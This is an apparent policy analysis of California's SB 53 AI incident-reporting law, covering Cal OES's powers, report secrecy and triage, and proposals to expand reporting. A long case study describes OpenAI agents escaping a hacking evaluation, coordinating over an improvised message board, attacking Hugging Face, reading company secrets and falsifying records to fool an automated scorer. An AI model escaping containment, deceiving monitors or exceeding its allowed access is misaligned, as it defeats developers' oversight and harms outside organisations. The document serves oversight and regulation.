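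An attorney general can sue a company that has broken the law, which helps hold companies accountable but discourages candid reports. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Jefferson Public Radio, 2026) reports that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its agents. A developer that fears a similar lawsuit will probably have its lawyers write anything it sends to his office.

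A new state body for AI could hire specialists who follow the same few companies for years. But it might have very few incidents to examine, so it would make more sense if it also did other work, such as supervising auditors. A neutral organisation with no power to punish, like NASA in aviation reporting, might receive more reports from developers, but another body would have to order any fixes.

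An emergency agency is used to working with police, hospitals and utilities, and could warn them quickly if the agent were still using the passwords. It is less clearly suited to a long investigation of how the agent fooled the developer's monitoring, which is what the two rivals would most want to know.

### From the Attorney General to Cal OES

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have put a Board of Frontier Models inside the Government Operations Agency, which also contains the state's Department of Technology. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the board would have issued guidance and set auditing standards, and the Attorney General could have requested unredacted copies of developers' records.

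SB 53 did not revive the board. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the July 2025 version had the Attorney General receive the reports, review them and sue developers that broke the law. By 5 September, the bill directed the reports to Cal OES instead.

| | Bill on 8 July 2025 | Amendments agreed in July | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives incident reports | Attorney General | Attorney General | Cal OES |
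| Summarises incidents each year | Nobody | Attorney General | Cal OES |
| Summarises employees' warnings each year | Nobody | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Sues over violations | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

The change of recipient seems to have no public explanation. It is not among the 13 changes that the committee's September analysis lists as narrowing the bill to address opposition. Trade groups had complained that the Attorney General lacked subject expertise, but they were objecting to his power to redefine which developers the law covered.

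Cal OES had some relevant experience from its work on generative AI and critical infrastructure. Public.Law's *Government Code section 11549.65* shows that this work included threats that could lead to "mass casualty events", which is close to SB 53's idea of a catastrophe. The agency also leads a cybersecurity centre that exchanges information with other parts of government.

The switch moved the reports from a separately elected official to an office that answers to the governor. A governor can now learn of an incident quickly and coordinate the state's response. But a governor who wanted to protect the state's AI industry would have more influence over who else heard about the incident.

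As in aviation, SB 53 separates the agency that receives reports, Cal OES, from the one that can punish the companies that send them, the Attorney General. But the separation is much weaker than in aviation, because Cal OES may send the Attorney General a developer's full report. SB 53 also lets the Attorney General, like Cal OES, pass incident reports to other officials, which suggests that legislators expected him to receive some.

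### The portal and the review

The developer in the example would file its report through a secure online portal linked from *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, Cal OES's web page for the cybersecurity centre it leads. The centre's mission is to make damaging cyber incidents less likely and less severe, and it coordinates information sharing among local, state and federal agencies, according to the bill-tracking site LegiPlex. In an August announcement, the Governor of California (2026) listed an expansion of the centre's role as the state's hub for cyber threat intelligence. A statute published by the legal website CounselStack also requires the centre to develop a playbook for collaboration on AI and cybersecurity by 1 January 2027.

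This centre is a sensible place to report misused passwords, but it is less suited to a report that a model helped somebody make a pathogen. Cal OES would need help from public health officials to understand such a report.

Large frontier developers also use the incident-reporting portal to submit summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, so officials can compare the summaries with incident reports. For example, if a developer wrote in January that its monitoring would catch an agent misusing passwords, then reported in March that the monitoring had missed such misuse, an official could ask why it failed.

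Cal OES must review every incident report from a developer, but the law doesn't define "review", so an official who read a report once and filed it would arguably have complied. The law also sets no deadline for the review and doesn't require Cal OES to record any conclusions or reply to the developer.

Cal OES may then send the report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. It could alert CISA, for instance, which might warn the cloud company. The statute doesn't require Cal OES to share reports, although CalMatters wrote shortly before the law took effect that the state would share them with legislators and Newsom.

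### The powers Cal OES lacks

The section of SB 53 on incident reporting, which CounselStack reproduces, gives Cal OES no power to investigate. The agency can't demand the agent's logs, interview the engineers, inspect the developer's computers or order it to improve its monitoring. The section expressly lets Cal OES make only rules that accept federal reporting requirements in place of the state's. The Attorney General enforces the penalties.

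Officials can still ask the developer follow-up questions. In the example, they would first want to know whether the passwords still worked, and the developer might tell them by phone, since most developers would rather stay on good terms with the state. If the developer refused to answer, Cal OES could refer the matter to the Attorney General. But the reporting section doesn't require developers to answer follow-up questions, so the Attorney General would need evidence of some other violation, such as a false statement in the report.

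This is hard to reconcile with how some of the law's supporters describe it. In a November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues call the approach "trust but verify". Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the approach "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". But Cal OES seems to have little power to verify incident reports. It can compare a report with the company's other documents, or with an employee warning passed on by the Attorney General. If the company's documents are consistent and no employee has come forward, the agency has to take the report largely on trust.

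Keeping Cal OES weak may have advantages. A developer may speak more freely to an agency that can't search its offices, and investigators who didn't understand frontier models could waste a lot of engineers' time in the middle of a crisis. But California could let Cal OES obtain logs and interview staff after a critical safety incident while leaving fines to the Attorney General. Congress made a similar choice with the National Transportation Safety Board, which can investigate but not punish. To get the full benefit of this separation, California would also have to limit what Cal OES could share with the Attorney General.

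### Staff and money

The Governor's budget for 2026–27 includes 1,914 positions and $3 billion for Cal OES, of which $2.2 billion is federal money, according to the California Senate Budget Committee. Most of this has little to do with AI, because the agency also manages grants, emergency communications and disaster recovery. The state does not appear to have published how many people work on SB 53 reports or how much the work costs.

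The California Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, asked for $4.3 million in one-time and ongoing funding to carry out its duties under SB 53, and expected to spend about $250,000 a year on consultants, according to Industry Insider's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs*. The request does not cover the work at Cal OES.

Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the California Report, told CalMatters that SB 53's effectiveness would depend heavily on the responsible agencies and their resources. Cal OES needs people who can tell a harmless deception from a dangerous one and who know what to ask when a report is vague. It probably doesn't need a large team, because there are so few developers, but these people are expensive to hire because AI companies want them too.

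At least one Cal OES employee has a relevant background. Michael Chen co-wrote the Carnegie report while at the University of Oxford, before he joined the agency. His co-author Cuéllar, who formerly led the working group, has since moved to Anthropic, which must file reports under SB 53 and has a stake in how California follows the Carnegie report's advice.

### Deciding which reports come first

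Ziosi and colleagues include triage, or how officials sort incident information by urgency and importance, among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. The current definition makes so few events reportable that officials should be able to read everything developers send, but they still have to decide which reports to act on and how fast.

Reports about ongoing dangers are the most urgent. If the agent's passwords still work, someone should call the cloud company the same day, but if the company has already changed every password, officials can spend a few weeks finding out how the agent avoided detection. Officials should also consider who else might be exposed. A fault in one developer's monitoring mainly concerns that developer, but a weakness in software that many companies use may call for a wider warning, even if the first incident did little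 damage.

Reports from the public will be harder to sort. Suppose 3,000 people complain about a chatbot's bad advice, and one security researcher reports that a frontier model's weights are for sale. If Cal OES reviewed a random tenth of the 3,001 reports, it would have a 90% chance of missing the researcher's. It would do better to filter for reports that include evidence, such as server logs or a sample of the stolen file, and send those to a specialist. The complaints might still matter to a consumer or health agency, but somebody would have to forward them.

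### The secrecy rules

SB 53's exemption from the California Public Records Act covers incident reports, warnings from covered employees, and summaries of internal-use risks. The exemption has no time limit, so nobody could use the Public Records Act to obtain a report even ten years later, after the developer has retired the model.

Before sharing an incident report with other officials, Cal OES or the Attorney General must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security or the developer's cybersecurity. They may still share a report that poses these risks. For example, an official could decide that warning CISA about the passwords mattered more than protecting a trade secret. But the law does not require officials to consider the risks of withholding a report, so a cautious official could easily justify not sharing it.

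Cal OES must limit access to "any reports related to internal use" of frontier models even further, to staff with a specific need to know. This rule is in the passage on risk summaries, but its wording could also cover reports of incidents involving internal models, such as the agent in the example. A specialist elsewhere in Cal OES might then have to show a need to read the report. That is reasonable if the report describes how to defeat a developer's monitoring, as long as someone tells the specialist that it exists.

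### Who learns from a report

SB 53 allows officials to share reports with agencies that have relevant expertise, as Bommasani and colleagues advised, but does not require it. For example, Cal OES can send a report about a pathogen to state or federal health officials, who know much more about pathogens than it does.

The list of permitted recipients oddly omits local governments and other states. If an AI agent attacked a county's water system, Cal OES could send the report to a state water agency but has no express permission to send it to the county. New York and Illinois will also have offices that receive this kind of report, and the three states could learn more by comparing reports.

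Developers are also missing from the list, although the working group had suggested sending them anonymised findings. The two rivals in the example could face the same problem the next day if they use similar agents and store their passwords in similar places. Cal OES might be able to warn them in general terms, as NASA does with its alerts, by telling developers to check whether their agents can reach passwords for outside servers. The records exemption lets the state refuse requests for a report, but it doesn't forbid officials from describing a hazard. However, SB 53 doesn't direct Cal OES to issue such warnings, and the agency's lawyers may read the list of recipients as complete.

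### Whether the secrecy is worth it

Security is the best reason to keep reports confidential, because an attacker might learn from the report in the example how to get past the developer's monitoring before engineers have repaired it. Publication would also embarrass a company that had found and reported a deception. A developer that trusts Cal OES to keep reports confidential may also volunteer details that the form does not require.

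The gain in candour is probably modest, because SB 53 does not keep reports out of court. The security argument also weakens once the developer has fixed its monitoring and other companies have checked theirs, because an account of the incident is then much more useful to engineers than to attackers.

Secrecy also makes it hard to check on the agency. Researchers used public data to find the late reports from medical device manufacturers, but nobody outside government could do the same with reports under SB 53. If Cal OES left a report unread for six months, the public would have no way of finding out, and even the developer might not know. The companies' own reporting does little to fill the gap, since only three of the 13 that Bommasani's group had recently studied regularly reported incidents, according to CalMatters.

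Without revealing technical details, California could publish the kind of incident in each report, how many days the developer took to report it, how long the review took, and whether Cal OES referred the report to anyone. Readers might still guess which developer was involved, so the state could wait a year before publishing. Publication would show whether developers were meeting the deadline and whether Cal OES was doing its job, but it would not give other developers the technical lessons they need.

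### The yearly summary

For now, the public's main source will be an annual summary that Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor from 1 January 2027. It must contain anonymised and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents Cal OES has reviewed since its last summary. Anyone will probably be able to read it, because the state's register of agency reports, State of California's *Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, has a column for a web link to each report.

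The summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, public safety, national security or a developer's cybersecurity. Officials can weigh those risks against the benefits when sharing reports, but not when writing the summary.

The summary may also contain very little. If the misused passwords were the only incident in 2027, Cal OES would have difficulty aggregating the information. It could write that there had been one case of deception, but other developers would learn nothing from that. It could instead describe the case, but that would make the company easier to identify. The summary would also come late. If the developer filed its report on 15 March 2027, the next summary would be due nine and a half months later.

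A summary could list no incidents even if some had occurred. It would leave out reports from the public that Cal OES chose not to review, and perhaps urgent notices that developers sent only to the police. It could also leave out events that the state did not consider critical safety incidents, which, according to Pho, include the Hugging Face breach.

The Attorney General must produce a separate yearly summary of employees' warnings, also starting in 2027. Legislators should read it alongside Cal OES's summary. If several employees had warned about hidden incidents and Cal OES had received no reports, legislators would have good reason to ask both agencies for more detail.

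### Plans for stronger powers

In September 2026, *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) directed the Government Operations Agency to consult Cal OES and national experts and recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. The resulting recommendations, which appeared in November, would widen incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

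UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency, reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control to order a shutdown. The order would take effect at once, though the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order when the danger passed. Cal OES would then investigate, identify lessons and update its safety guidance.

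That would require the agency to investigate AI incidents only if they led to a shutdown. It would not have to investigate the week of misused passwords if the developer had already stopped the agent, although officials might learn more from that incident than from a dramatic emergency. Requiring the agency to investigate every critical safety incident would be more useful, and it need not cost much more because there are so few reports.

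The November recommendations would require licensed outside auditors to test frontier models continually and give state regulators their unredacted findings. Officials could then check a developer's account of an incident against an auditor's. This would work best if the same officials received both. The Government Operations Agency must already set the criteria for these auditors under a law that Newsom signed in September. SB 1047, which he vetoed two years earlier, would have placed its board in the same agency. If that agency receives the auditors' findings while Cal OES keeps the incident reports, the two agencies will need to exchange them routinely.

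The recommendations have no legal force without legislation. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on them by 1 December, and that Newsom planned an executive order the following week so agencies could start preparing before the bills passed. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has called the recommendations a starting point and promised to work with the Legislature on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", but that promise does not specify whether Cal OES would keep the reports.

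## The first test: the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

The push for stronger powers followed an incident that California's reporting law probably did not cover. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Investigators from two AI safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, later examined the incident. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it. They were mainly trying to learn how to cheat on the test. Between 10 and 13 July, they ran their own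 code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. No injuries were reported.

### Who disclosed what, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day (OpenAI, 2026). On 5 August, OpenAI staff gave more details at a security conference. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI also said it had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities.

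If the breach had been reportable under SB 53, and OpenAI had discovered it on 20 July, a report would have been due on 4 August. By then the company had told the public more than the four short items the law requires. Considering only what happened after 20 July, the state would have learned little more if the law had applied.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the weeks before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found that agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents that were using the board to move through OpenAI's network, but decided not to stop the evaluation. When OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, the leaders handling it did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents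 had been communicating.

If the law had required a report within 15 days whenever agents escaped their restrictions, whether or not anyone was hurt, a report on the June alert would have been due by 12 July, in the middle of the attack. A report on the late May observations would have been due by mid-June, more than three weeks before the attack. An official who read a report in June might have asked whether OpenAI had fixed the problem before it resumed testing. Cal OES could not have ordered a pause, so the attack might still have happened, but the question could have alerted people who needed to know about the May observations.

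Nobody outside OpenAI has publicly examined how the company handled these warnings. METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI to study only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, mostly from 7 to 13 July. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach or the company's own investigation. Their work was unusually open by the industry's standards, but OpenAI chose which questions they could ask and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators said they had disclosed any removals that were important to their conclusions. They took no payment from the company.

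### Applying the law's four categories

Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require an injury, a death or a catastrophe, and the breach caused none of these. Most people would call the agents' escape a loss of control, but the law counts a loss of control only if it causes injury or death.

The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer, and it requires no injury. Arnold and Llerena applied its elements to the breach in July, when little information was public, and concluded that the breach was arguably not reportable.

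They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, since the agents had gotten around its restrictions and then tried to complete its test with stolen information. But the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task. Getting around a restriction does not necessarily involve deception, and the public accounts did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

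Arnold and Llerena thought it easier to show that the behaviour occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills and had not planned for an attack on a real company. They thought the hardest requirement to meet was that the deception demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Autonomous hacking potentially makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in AI. The incident caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of a catastrophe.

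### What the August findings changed

The METR and Redwood report supplied some of the missing evidence of deception. At least 20% of the agents whose records were studied had shown a clear interest in tampering with them. More than 7% of the records contained false entries that agents had created deliberately. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a shorter account of the findings, adds that these were small tests and easy to notice. The investigators did not see an agent alter the original copies of the records.

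The agents aimed most of this effort at an automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their records and disqualify them for cheating. Whenever the investigators found an agent explaining in its reasoning why it wanted to tamper with its records, it wanted to fool the scorer. Greenblatt writes that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". In one of the most serious examples, an agent proposed a malicious change to some software and described it misleadingly.

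SB 53 does not specify whether trying to fool a scorer counts as deception "against the frontier developer." It probably does, because OpenAI was relying on the scorer much as an exam board relies on a marking machine. A student who forges her working to fool the machine has deceived the board, even if no examiner reads her paper. It would also be odd if a model that fooled only automated monitors never triggered the law, since no company has enough staff to read everything its agents do.

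The law also requires that the agents used deception to subvert the developer's "controls or monitoring". A scorer is meant to measure performance, not to keep a model from doing harm, so it may not count as a control. But the agents were learning to falsify the kind of record that safety staff would read to find out what an agent had done. A regulator could argue that this subverted monitoring, whatever the agents hoped to gain from it. OpenAI could reply that the law's wording depends on the purpose of the deception, and that the agents' purpose was to get a passing grade.

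The August findings also make it easier to connect the deception with catastrophic risk. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents broke into Hugging Face to look for clues about how the scorer worked, as part of their effort to fool it and deceive their own developer. The law's list of ways a model could cause a catastrophe includes both unsupervised cyberattacks and evading a developer's control. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world.

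However, the law requires that the manner of the deception demonstrate the increased risk. The false entries were minor, and the agents did not need them to get into Hugging Face. Someone could reasonably conclude that the break-in demonstrated a serious risk but the deception did not. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, also concludes that the incident probably falls below the state laws' thresholds. After August, OpenAI would have found it harder to defend a decision not to report, but would still have had a respectable argument.

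The answer depends on evidence of this kind, which is itself a problem. The falsified records became public only because OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Arnold and Llerena point out that incident reporting is meant to obtain such information, so a law that requires a report only once the information is known defeats the purpose.

### The exception for evaluations

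A common explanation of why SB 53 did not apply is that the breach happened during an evaluation. Two news outlets described this exclusion too broadly. KQED reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local described reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation.

The exception is in the deception category and covers only "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes it. It would apply if OpenAI had given a model a secret and a reason to lie about it, to see whether it would lie. ExploitGym, the test the agents were taking, instead measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The exception also doesn't affect the other three categories. If agents escaped from a hacking test and shut down a hospital's ventilation, and a patient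 was hurt, the developer would have to report it as a loss of control.

If developers mistakenly came to believe that everything in an evaluation was exempt, they might not check whether an incident was reportable.

The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing on the breach, said that developers must report incidents resulting in death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It left out deception, the only category that might have applied to the breach.

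### The hearing of 10 August

Two Assembly committees held that hearing on 10 August, three weeks after OpenAI's announcement. According to the transcript published by CalMatters, John Lindsay of OpenAI said he could not yet legally classify the incident because the investigation was unfinished. He offered to discuss the question with the committees later.

Jonathan Snow, who leads the homeland security division at Cal OES, was more definite. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, asked him whether the state's portal had received any reports. Snow replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their incidents, but that OpenAI's "did not meet the threshold". He didn't say whether any other report had arrived.

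Neither Bauer-Kahan nor Snow mentioned deception in this exchange. Bauer-Kahan listed the thresholds as the size of the model and the company, 50 deaths or injuries, and $1 billion in damage. She had earlier applied the casualty and damage thresholds to loss of control, although a single injury is enough for that category. Snow did not explain how his office had reached its conclusion, which he gave 16 days before METR and Redwood published their evidence of falsified records. It is therefore unclear whether Cal OES had considered the deception provision, the only part of the law that might have covered the breach.

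Bauer-Kahan also said that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed, and that it was unclear whether any company was complying. If she meant the size thresholds, her claim seems to conflict with the San Francisco Public Press, which counted five companies that met them in 2025. But her doubt about compliance was fair, because the reports are secret. She thought the companies' voluntary disclosures would probably be more useful to the state than anything it would receive under SB 53.

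Snow acknowledged that the state knew about the incidents because of voluntary disclosure. He said Cal OES had briefed frontier developers on their reporting duties since the breach, was preparing procedures for serious AI incidents, and was still evaluating the law's thresholds.

A spokesperson for the agency later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is sensible for ordinary incidents, such as a criminal tricking an OpenAI accountant into giving away a password. But the Hugging Face breach had no human attacker, as Snow himself had told the committees. OpenAI's own models chose the target and carried out the attack, which is much closer to the danger that led legislators to pass the law.

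The state could still investigate the breach by other means, whether or not OpenAI had owed Cal OES a report. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation, and in November he sued the company over cyberattacks by its agents. In the week of OpenAI's technical report, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. Subpoenas and lawsuits can produce evidence that Cal OES has no power to demand, but they are slow and give a company good reason to say as little as possible in the meantime.

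### Would SB 1047 have covered the breach?

Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047. In July he defended SB 53 to KQED, saying he had worked with the governor to make it "meaningful and impactful". He later told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the breach. The bill's text provides good but not conclusive support for that view.

SB 1047 counted an event as a safety incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in one of four ways, whether or not it involved injury or deception. Two of the four describe the breach well. One was a model acting autonomously in a way no user had requested. OpenAI had asked its agents to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face. The other was a critical failure of the controls on a model. The agents had evaded the controls meant to isolate them and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud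 systems.

The remaining question is whether the breach demonstrably increased the risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. OpenAI could have argued that the breach only revealed an existing risk, because the model was just as capable the day before. Wiener could have replied that hundreds of agents holding another company's credentials are more dangerous than the same agents in isolation. I would be surprised if a court had accepted OpenAI's argument, since almost no failure of a model's controls would then count. But OpenAI's lawyers could still have disputed whether the increase in risk was demonstrable.

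SB 1047 could have covered the breach without preventing it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the bill's audits and other obligations could have helped prevent incidents like this one. That is possible, but an annual audit might easily have missed a weakness that agents discovered in May and were exploiting widely by July. A duty to report would at least have applied to this failure.

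### The same gap at other companies

In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that a model had escaped containment, and that other developers, including Google DeepMind and Meta, could have had incidents without disclosing them. Meta disclosed an incident within weeks.

Whether incidents come to light can depend on whether a company looks for them. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August hearing that a testing partner had left the models connected to the internet by mistake. The models had been told that they had no internet access, and they treated the organisations' systems as part of the exercise. These cases are even further from SB 53's definition than OpenAI's, because they involved no injury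 and no apparent deception of Anthropic. One also involved a model below the frontier, to which the reporting duty does not apply.

Anthropic's search is also the best evidence so far for the working group's claim that reports of one company's failure can help another find a shared fault. Anthropic ran the search because OpenAI's disclosure was public. SB 53 does not require Cal OES to warn other developers, so a confidential report to the agency might never have reached Anthropic. Requiring developers to report more kinds of events would therefore not produce this benefit unless the state also shared what it learned.

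Voluntary disclosure has gaps too. Mission Local reports that in September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an incident the company had not disclosed, in which agents took over a German website in May. OpenAI had been fairly open about the Hugging Face breach, but Hugging Face had already announced that attack. A company faces less pressure to disclose an incident when nobody else knows about it.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

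On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. The company had opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It now wanted developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. Engadget reported that by such incidents OpenAI meant conduct that "could bypass" an outside organisation's security and expose its private data. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

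A monitoring duty would fix a weakness in SB 53, whose reporting rules don't require developers to look for incidents. The word "could" also helps, because it covers failed attempts. But the law would also have to require developers to report what they found, because monitoring alone doesn't inform the state. OpenAI's definition also leaves out some events that officials would want to know about. It would cover the Hugging Face breach, but not an agent reading its own developer's secrets. OpenAI's agents did this during the same incident, when they read 956 secrets stored in the company's own systems. The definition might also leave out an agent that shut down a water plant without reading confidential data.

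Some observers doubted the company's motives. Darren Kimura, who runs a firm that makes AI control systems, said in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that new requirements could become a "moat" that protects established companies from smaller rivals, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary. OpenAI had made a similar point in 2025, when it was arguing for fewer state rules, telling Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but young companies often could not.

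OpenAI says its new safeguards required a lot of engineering work, delayed its research and used meaningful amounts of computing power. It had already decided to spend more on monitoring its models' reasoning, so a legal duty to do so would burden it less than a rival that had not. California could limit this advantage by applying the monitoring duty only to large frontier developers. Reporting is a much smaller burden. A start-up might struggle to pay for continuous monitoring, but it could still write a one-page account of a break-in.

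A large company can also gain by influencing what a law leaves out. OpenAI's proposed definition closely matches an incident it had already disclosed, and the company hopes that compatible state laws will eventually become a national standard. If California adopted the proposal as written, a narrow definition chosen in the weeks after one breach could eventually apply nationwide. Klonick (2026) goes further in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, arguing that self-serving hype about the breach is steering regulators towards the wrong fixes.

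These are good reasons for legislators to write their own definition, but not to reject the idea. A company that has just lost control of its agents knows things about the problem that legislators do not, even if it also has a stake in how the problem is solved.

### Broader triggers and the power to change them

Arnold and Llerena would greatly expand the list of reportable events. They want developers to report stolen weights and loss of control even when nobody has been hurt. They also propose three broader grounds for reporting: information that is unexpected, indicates advanced capabilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or demonstrates a failure of safety or security. Deception could still trigger a report but would no longer be necessary.

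The Hugging Face breach would qualify on all three of the broader grounds. The late May observations probably would too, because agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate and reach the internet. Covering the May events is the main advantage over OpenAI's definition, which would count them only if someone had recognised that the agents could go on to attack another company.

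AI agents do unexpected things all the time. If every surprise required a separate report, a developer that runs thousands of agents could send Cal OES one every hour, and the report about the message board might go unread. Arnold and Llerena would keep most reports short and reserve detailed disclosures for a narrower list of serious events. They also suggest periodic reports, in which companies could combine and anonymise less urgent incidents. For example, a developer might report each quarter how often its agents had reached the internet without permission, and describe separately any case in which they had got into another company's systems. I think this is better than requiring a separate report each time, but the combined reports would need minimum contents, or they could become as uninformative as the summaries that some medical device manufacturers file.

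A legislature is unlikely to choose the right list at the first attempt. Arnold and Llerena therefore want an agency to have limited power to refine the list by rule, and power to investigate after a serious event. The agency could then add unauthorised communication between agents to the list this year and remove it later if it proved harmless.

### What legislators have done

OpenAI made its request ten days before California's legislative session ended on 31 August, which left little time for an amendment. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes a large package of AI bills passed that session, including bills on employment decisions and chatbots. CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* reports that the Legislature also passed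 SB 813, which concerns independent organisations that verify AI systems. These organisations might uncover incidents that a company had missed or ignored, but there is no sign that the Legislature changed SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident.

Newsom's office has defended the existing law as "designed to be updated based on evolving threats". His November recommendations, which four lawmakers have used as the basis for draft bills, would widen incident reporting and shorten the deadline to 48 hours. The shorter deadline would have made almost no difference in the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI told the public the day after it traced the attack to its agents. A wider definition of a reportable incident could have mattered much more, if it covered what OpenAI's staff saw in May and if their observations were enough to start the reporting period.
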